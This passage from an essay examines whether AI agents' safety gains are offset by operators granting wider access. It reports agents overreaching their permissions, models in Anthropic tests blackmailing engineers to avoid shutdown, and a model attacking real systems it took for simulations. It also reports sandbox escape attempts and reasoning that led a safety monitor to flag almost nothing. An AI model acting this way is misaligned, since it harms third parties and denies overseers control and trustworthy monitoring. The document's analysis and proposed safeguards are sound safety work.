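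Some of the results suggest that an operator's daily experience with an agent is a poor guide to how often it overreaches. Across the 24 combinations, how often agents finished the task did not correlate with how often they overreached, so a firm can learn little from an agent's excellent work about whether it stays within its limits. More than a third of the overreach happened in tasks where the extra action did no direct harm to safety or privacy. An operator who counts only damage would miss those cases and think the agent more careful than it is.

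Agents might make up for this if they became more careful as the stakes rose. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this with 91 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the forbidden action did direct harm in one version and none in the other. The agents overreached in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 20.8% of the harmless ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Only one of the four models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was clearly more careful when the forbidden action would do harm.

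The harness can also affect how often an agent overreaches. GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and in 18.9% in the third. A firm that moves its agent to a new harness to give it more tools may therefore change the agent's behaviour, even though the model is the same.

The wording of instructions can make an even bigger difference. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code pairs of tasks that differed only in whether they spelled out what the agent had permission to do. Its rate of overreach was 17.1% without that statement and zero with it.

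An agent's record on small jobs may be a poor guide to how it will handle large ones, because people often describe small jobs more precisely. An engineer might tell an agent exactly which test table to clean, then later ask it to "sort out the billing system". If the agent's record was clean because its instructions were precise, it may not stay clean when the jobs become broader and vaguer.

Another test, *SNARE* (2026), found overreach in 19.51% of harmless coding tasks. In one task, which involved moving data between databases, all four combinations of agent and model it examined exposed passwords for live systems. The overall rate is close to the 19.2% that Zhang and colleagues found. Both tests sought out situations likely to cause overreach, so the similar rates show that such situations are easy to find, not that agents overreach in a fifth of ordinary jobs.

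### Does trained caution carry over?

Developers face a similar problem when they train a model to be careful, because the training can't cover every situation it will meet. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They attributed this mainly to the models' safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of conversations without tools. That training had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but it didn't carry over well to agents that could act.

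Giving a chatbot its first tools is an extreme case of widening permissions. A model that can only produce text might refuse every harmful request for a year, but its record would include no situation where it could have deleted a file.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by training the AI on thousands of scenarios similar to the test. Examples in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, and examples in which it also explained its values reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

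But a better test score didn't always mean a more careful model. Training on scenarios like these had brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, yet the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make problems harder to detect without reducing them much overall.

A firm can create the same problem without training the agent. Suppose its engineers add a line to the agent's instructions after every mistake. After a few months, the agent has a clean record on the firm's usual jobs. Much of that record may come from the list of corrections, which doesn't cover the payroll system the firm now wants to connect it to.

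Other training carried over better. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas. These conversations were not much like the test, in which the AI had to act for itself, but they produced the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The model also did better on a broader set of safety checks. Adding tools to training conversations helped too, even though the model didn't need to use them.

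So caution can carry over from one setting to another, and the reasons a model learns for behaving well seem to matter more than the number of good examples it has seen. These experiments used older models and mostly tested deliberate misconduct, such as blackmail and sabotage. They don't show whether the same training would stop an agent from deleting the wrong database by mistake.

An operator can't easily tell which kind of caution an agent has learned. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical safety fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes behaviour, if they had earlier been trained on different documents. Two agents might therefore behave alike on familiar jobs but differently once they have broader access.

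### Models that took real systems for simulations

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its models had broken into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

Anthropic found three such incidents when it searched 141,006 test runs. Its fuller assessment in September added a fourth and reported that one of the first three had involved four separate runs. The first three incidents therefore account for six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Somebody who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six.

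Anthropic later recreated the conditions in a simulation, with a task the model could solve only by exceeding its authorised limits. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. An automated system was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the true rate in such situations may be lower. Even so, a failure that is very rare across all of a model's work can be the usual result in one kind of situation.

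In the real incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used a password that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear signs that they were real. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger signs that it was real, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

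Another model, which Anthropic used only internally, spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not. During the task, it classified 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system. A separate copy of the model classified 66% that way when researchers showed it the same evidence piece by piece. The model could recognise the signs, but it interpreted them differently when accepting them would have meant giving up on its task.

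Anthropic suggests that because models do much of their training in simulated environments, they may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. After moving from test systems to live ones, an agent with that tendency might treat a customer database as another test copy. The PocketOS agent made a related mistake. It wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system.

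Clear limits worked much better than signs of realism. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company that it recognised as real, because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Researchers replayed the moment with different additions to the text:

| What the researchers added | Replays in which the model still accessed or attacked the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
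| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message to the model saying that access was prohibited | 0% |

As in the coding tasks, the model's caution depended heavily on whether someone had stated the limit. In most of the replays where the model continued after the notice, it only read information, but reading alone can leak confidential data.

Anthropic's pre-release checks hadn't indicated misbehaviour this serious. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training on respecting limits. The version without that training scored slightly worse on safety tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it, which it now considers a mistake. If a developer with thousands of tests couldn't clearly distinguish the two versions, an operator with a few weeks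 of experience is unlikely to be able to.

A model's explanations can also make its record look better than it is. During the incident, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. An engineer who checks an agent's work by reading its summaries could make the same mistake.

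These incidents were far from normal office work, because the models had been told to break into computers and lacked the safeguards Anthropic includes in its products. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But it also occurred without the misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

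### Are newer models careful in more situations?

Newer models have improved on several of these tests, which is the strongest reason for optimism. Anthropic compared eight models in the simulated hacking exercise and in ordinary software jobs. The models could finish the software jobs only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated area meant to contain them.

| Model, roughly from oldest to newest | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
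|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is much more careful than Mythos 5 on both tests. Attempts to leave the sandbox have become much less common overall. Progress in the hacking exercise is less steady, and Opus 5 took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 did.

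In the two columns, care in one setting does not appear to predict care in the other. When the eight models are ranked from most to least careful on each test, the correlation between the rankings is zero. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking runs. Sonnet 4.6 had the worst sandbox record but did better than average in the hacking exercise. Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion, and Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order. But a customer who had seen only the sandbox results would have formed the wrong impression of several models.

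The newer models' results may exaggerate the danger. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, and they might not take such actions on a real system. But models have mistaken real systems for simulations before, so an operator can't rely on that.

Another improvement is harder to explain as training for the test. Anthropic scored models from 1 to 10 on biased reasoning, such as explaining away a rule or a sign that a system is real. Most older models averaged between about 4.5 and 6, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. Anthropic hadn't been tracking this behaviour closely before the incidents, so the improvement seems to be a side effect of other changes in training. In another experiment, a version of Mythos 5 with more varied training on respecting limits averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released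 version. Like the work by Kutasov and colleagues, this suggests that developers can teach caution that extends beyond the situations used in training.

Agents that ask when they are unsure might also cope better with access to unfamiliar systems. Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often as tasks get harder. If it also asks more often when it reaches an unfamiliar system, it could avoid some mistakes that nobody had tested for.

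Zhang and colleagues found that agents overreached in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of other runs. The difference held after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work. It may still reflect differences between tasks, since an agent may be more likely to ask when the limit is easy to see. In Yue's case, for example, the agent seems to have lost the instruction to wait.

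In that study, a simulated user answered every question, refused anything outside the agent's authority and never got tired, but an operator who leaves an agent running overnight won't be there to answer.

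## What would keep better judgment from being offset by wider access?

The most reliable way to keep a safety gain is to set limits that stay in place however much the operator trusts the agent. Because wider permissions cause harm through exposure and loss, a firm can protect the gain by limiting either or both. The evidence is stronger for some measures than for others, and nobody has tested whether any of them reduces risk compensation by operators of AI agents.

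### Limiting what an agent can damage

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current job requires. An agent that tidies customer records would get a login for only the customer table, so it couldn't delete the database or see the payroll. A narrower access token would have protected PocketOS's data however badly the agent behaved.

It is hard to work out what access each job requires. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* lists several research systems that try to automate this, including Progent, which generates rules about which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. Without such a system, engineers have to write narrow permissions by hand. If they grant too little access, the agent stops halfway through a job, and an engineer who gets tired of this may give the agent full access.

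An isolated environment, such as a test copy of a database, confines mistakes to things the firm can do without. But some work eventually has to happen on live systems, where this protection is gone and mistakes do more harm.

Backups protect against a bad deletion only if the agent can't delete them too, and they can't reverse a leak. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make it clearer which actions people can reverse. Operators could then loosen permissions where mistakes are easy to fix and keep them tight elsewhere.

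Software can also block certain actions under every setting, so a person who wants to delete a live database must do it without the agent. This resembles the limit on useful access in the economic model, beyond which extra care does lower the risk. The block is somewhat inconvenient on the rare occasions when the deletion is legitimate.

A ban works only if the software recognises the forbidden action. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools into categories, such as deleting or spending, from their developers' descriptions. In a simulated ban on each category, it missed 14% of the tools in the banned category and blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so misses may be rarer in ordinary use, but Yan concludes that such a classifier isn't reliable enough to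 be a security boundary by itself. It would be safer for the database to refuse the deletion.

### Limiting what it does unchecked

Permissions can outlast the reason for granting them. A rule that an engineer writes for one migration may still let the agent change live data six months later. A time-limited grant would expire after the job or after a few hours, and the engineer would have to decide whether to renew it. But if renewal requests come up too often, people will accept them without reading them, as they do with approval prompts.

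A budget for irreversible actions limits how many an agent can take before a person has to renew the budget. Suppose a firm allows its agents 100 irreversible actions a month, and one in 1,000 goes severely wrong. The firm should expect one severe failure every ten months, whether the agents run for 50 hours a month or 500. Longer runs add no severe harm of this kind unless someone raises the budget. But PocketOS lost its storage through a single deletion, so a firm would also need to limit how much one action can destroy. The case for budgets rests on arithmetic like this rather than on trials.

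People can also review only a limited number of actions, so it makes sense to focus on those with the highest stakes. In the first worked example, after the firm widened its permissions, its agents took 16,000 unchecked consequential actions a month, and its expected monthly loss was $100,000. Suppose 320 of those actions are irreversible and account for $80,000 of the loss. An engineer could review them all at about 15 each working day. Catching half of the severe mistakes among them would save $40,000 a month. Reviewing 320 randomly chosen actions with the same skill would save about $1,000.

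Catching half may be optimistic, since the testers in Anthropic's study caught far fewer than half of the dangerous commands. Automatic review could handle the remaining actions.

Reviews also need to come at the right moment. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm steps partway through a task rather than approve everything at the end. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent that can't run one deletion command may look for another way to delete the same files.

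### Why people's own rules blocked less overreach

Operators could also set rules before a run of good behaviour makes caution seem unnecessary. Yan's August 2026 experiment suggests that this works only if the rules determine the decision. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task.

| Permission design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked |
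|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Automatic review that asks when unsure | 44 | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Users' own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

After adjusting for differences between the actions, Yan found that people with their own rules blocked less overreach than people who approved every action (by 20 percentage points) and people with automatic review (by 14.5 points). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

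Participants wrote one rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as approval prompts. They approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, a person had explicitly approved 133.

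It isn't clear why this group approved so much more than the others. People who had forbidden a category never saw the prompts they would have refused, which pushes up the approval rate. But that can't explain the whole difference. Even when the total includes the overreach that the rules blocked, 60% of it went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who approved each action. Writing rules may have made people feel protected, which would be a form of risk compensation, but the experiment didn't test for that. The later recruits also all joined the rules group, so the groups may have differed from the start.

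A firm rule against reading private information could have worked well. Both of the assistant's attempts to read it were overreach, so forbidding them would not have hindered the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants forbade it, though they had no way of knowing what the assistant would try.

The automatic reviewer flagged all seven overreach actions, plus three that the task required. But unlike Claude Code's auto mode, it couldn't block anything. It could only refer actions to the user, who often approved them. Blocking everything it flagged would have prevented all the overreach, but also the three required actions.

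Most of the overreach was mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, and no real money or data was at risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people use rules than about severe harm.

Yan suggests helping people write narrower rules. If someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the software could offer to allow that recipient and keep asking about new ones. This is in some tension with Salerno and colleagues, who advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. The user has to confirm the new rule, but a tired user may confirm it as carelessly as they approved the messages. For reversible actions, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, which would leave more attention for irreversible ones.

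### Widening access in stages

An operator can widen access a step at a time and withdraw it after a failure, as Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, did with freeways in 2026. Waymo had allowed its cars onto freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In May, it paused freeway driving after several cars drove into sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). It updated its software during a six-week recall and began returning to freeways in late July, starting in Phoenix (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

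On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction zone and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade. The department said the construction-zone incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo replied that neither incident had caused a collision or injury, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.

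Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles, up to June 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. But Waymo's 82% comes only from surface streets, because its cars haven't driven enough on freeways for a separate comparison, so even an accurate record was little help in predicting what would happen on freeways.

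A firm could copy several features of California's response. The state acted on dangerous behaviour before anyone was hurt, which matters because severe failures are too rare to be the only warning. It withdrew access to freeways but left the cars on surface streets. It also asked for evidence that the cars could safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, so better average performance wouldn't be enough. If an agent tried to delete the wrong records, a firm could take away its access to live data and let it continue on test copies, even if a reviewer had stopped the deletion in time.

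Waymo returned to freeways in July, when it thought it had improved its cars' handling of construction zones enough, but the problem recurred within four months. A company that loses business during a pause has a reason to accept its own fix too easily. Few firms that use agents have an outside regulator to decide whether a fix is good enough, but a security team with the power to refuse wider access could help.

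These reports don't show that Waymo moved onto freeways because its cars had done well on surface streets, so the case isn't evidence of risk compensation. Granting access in stages wouldn't prevent compensation either, since each successful stage becomes a reason to grant more. But with stages, operators can discover a failure while the agent's access is still limited.

### Treating agents as insider risks

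Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants firms to rely less on trust in the model. In October, he proposed treating AI models like insiders with access to important systems, who could make mistakes or come under an attacker's control even if they mean no harm (Nadella, 2026, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*). A firm would limit each model's privileges, log its activity and contain its actions. He argues that a provider's assurances don't relieve the firm of responsibility. His seven rules include an emergency brake and "trust the model the least", according to *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026).

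A firm that took this literally wouldn't widen permissions just because an agent seemed more careful, so the third link in the claim would fail. The firm would also give up some benefits, since an agent that really had become twice as careful would get no additional work. Firms give trusted employees more access than new ones, so the comparison with insiders doesn't settle how much a good record should count. An emergency brake helps only if someone can use it in time, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

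Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, applies similar priorities to the models themselves. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that behaved this way would make permission limits more effective, because it would stop at a failed login instead of searching other files for a token. But it would also be showing better judgment, so operators might respond by loosening the same limits. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

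### Making operators pay for outsiders' losses

Operators have less reason to keep these limits if other people bear the losses. Liability can change that by making a firm pay when its agent harms others. In the economic model, suppose the agent's care is 4, and an incident costs the firm 1 unit and its customers another 4. The permissions the firm chooses then depend on how much of the 5 units it has to pay.

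| What an incident costs the firm | Scope it chooses | Incident chance |
|---|---|---|
| Its own loss (1 unit) | 3 | 53% |
| Its own loss and half its customers' (3 units) | 1 | 22% |
| The whole loss (5 units) | 0 | 0% |
| Nothing, because an insurer pays for a fixed premium | 4 | 63% |

A firm that is liable for the whole loss will still widen its agents' permissions as the agents improve, but only when the benefits outweigh the losses to everyone, including its customers.

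Insurance helps ensure that customers get their money, but it can create moral hazard. If the insurer covers everything for a fixed premium, the firm grants more access than it would with no liability. Insurers can reduce this by leaving part of the loss with the firm. If the firm had to pay the first 3 units itself, it would choose a scope of 1, as in the second row. The Munich taxi company did something similar when it charged drivers for part of the repairs. An insurer could also charge more for wider permissions, or refuse to cover an agent that can delete its own backups.

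An insurer needs to know how losses vary with use to set such prices. That evidence is starting to appear for driverless cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. An insurer of agents would need a similar measure of use, such as running hours or the number of irreversible actions.

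Liability deters a firm less when the firm can't pay or nobody knows it was responsible. A small firm might go bankrupt long before it had compensated its customers, so the threat of having to cover all their losses would do little to deter it. The threat of lawsuits also gives firms a reason to keep incidents quiet, which makes it harder for others to learn from them.

### Should vendors hide safety gains?

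If operators respond to the safety they perceive, a vendor could protect a safety gain by keeping it secret. This works in the economic model, where the chance of an incident was 22% for an operator who missed the improvement and 53% for one who judged it correctly. If customers lose 4 units in each incident, secrecy would cut their average loss from 2.11 units to 0.88.

But operators need accurate information to choose the safer of two agents, and if they can't tell which one is safer, vendors have less reason to improve safety. Operators might also waste attention on mistakes the new agent no longer makes. Secrecy may not work either, because operators would still see the agent stop and ask questions, and might overestimate how much it had improved. If customers discovered that a vendor had misled them about safety, they might also stop believing its warnings.

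Limiting permissions can achieve the same reduction as secrecy without misleading anyone. If the operator knows how careful the agent has become but keeps the old permissions, the incident chance is still 22%. The operator gives up the same benefit as under secrecy, but knows what it is giving up and can reconsider.

More detailed information could also reduce compensation by operators who overestimate an improvement. A vendor might report that its new agent makes half as many wrongful deletions but leaks confidential files as often as before. An operator would then have a reason to loosen the limits on deleting files but keep those on accessing confidential ones. Operators can't rely on how safe they feel, since participants in Yan's experiment reported a high level of control under all three designs, even though the design that used their own rules protected them less.

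### What vendors and firms would have to publish

To detect an offset, researchers would need to know how much severe harm agents cause and how people use them, both before and after a model changes. Suppose a vendor releases a more careful model and publishes these hypothetical monthly figures:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Irreversible actions per agent | 200 | 360 |
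| Severe incidents per million irreversible actions | 20 | 10 |
| Severe incidents per 1,000 agents | 4 | 3.6 |
| Severe incidents in total | 40 | 54 |

The vendor could truthfully announce that severe incidents per action had halved, but incidents per agent fell by only 10%. If each agent had still taken 200 irreversible actions, there would have been 2 incidents per 1,000 agents, so the extra actions offset 80% of the gain. Total incidents rose by 35% because there were more agents. That increase in agents counts as risk compensation only if people added agents because the agents seemed safer.

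Vendors and firms would also have to publish the average loss per incident, how long agents ran, how many of their actions were effectively checked, and how many agents could change live systems or read confidential data. Otherwise, researchers could miss the offset if incidents became larger but no more frequent.

Waymo already publishes much of the equivalent for its cars, including the miles driven in each location, crashes grouped by outcome, and data files that let other people check its calculations. US rules require it to report even minor crashes, so it can't disclose only the flattering ones. It advises readers to look at crash rates instead of totals, because more driving brings more crashes. Rates are useful for judging how well the cars drive, but detecting an offset requires both rates and totals. Waymo also combines most of its results across software versions, so it is hard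 to tell what changed after a particular update.

Waymo considers whether driverless cars could increase crashes by increasing traffic. It says total driving would have to rise by more than 80% for that to happen, but its own crash rates imply a much larger margin. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars have 0.67, so the cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. But if someone takes a driverless taxi instead of a train, the trip replaces no driving, and every mile adds some risk of a crash.

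Incidents are harder to count for agents than for cars because a leak, unlike most crashes, can go unnoticed for years. A firm that searches its logs more carefully will also find more incidents. Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'* reports that Nadella has called for tamper-proof activity logs, independent audits and disclosure of security failures. These would make incident counts more trustworthy, but firms would also have to agree on what counts as a severe incident.

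Figures from before and after a release can't show why permissions changed. To find out, a vendor would have to give the new model to a random half of its customers first.

Most firms would have too few severe incidents to learn much from their own figures. Suppose 10,000 agents had 40 incidents a month before a new model whose better judgment would halve that number. About 20 would remain if wider access offset none of the improvement, and about 40 if it offset all of it. Chance typically moves a count of 40 by about six in either direction, so one month of data would usually be enough to tell which had happened. But a firm that went from four incidents a year to two couldn't tell whether its agents were safer or it had been lucky. A vendor or regulator would need to pool figures from many firms.
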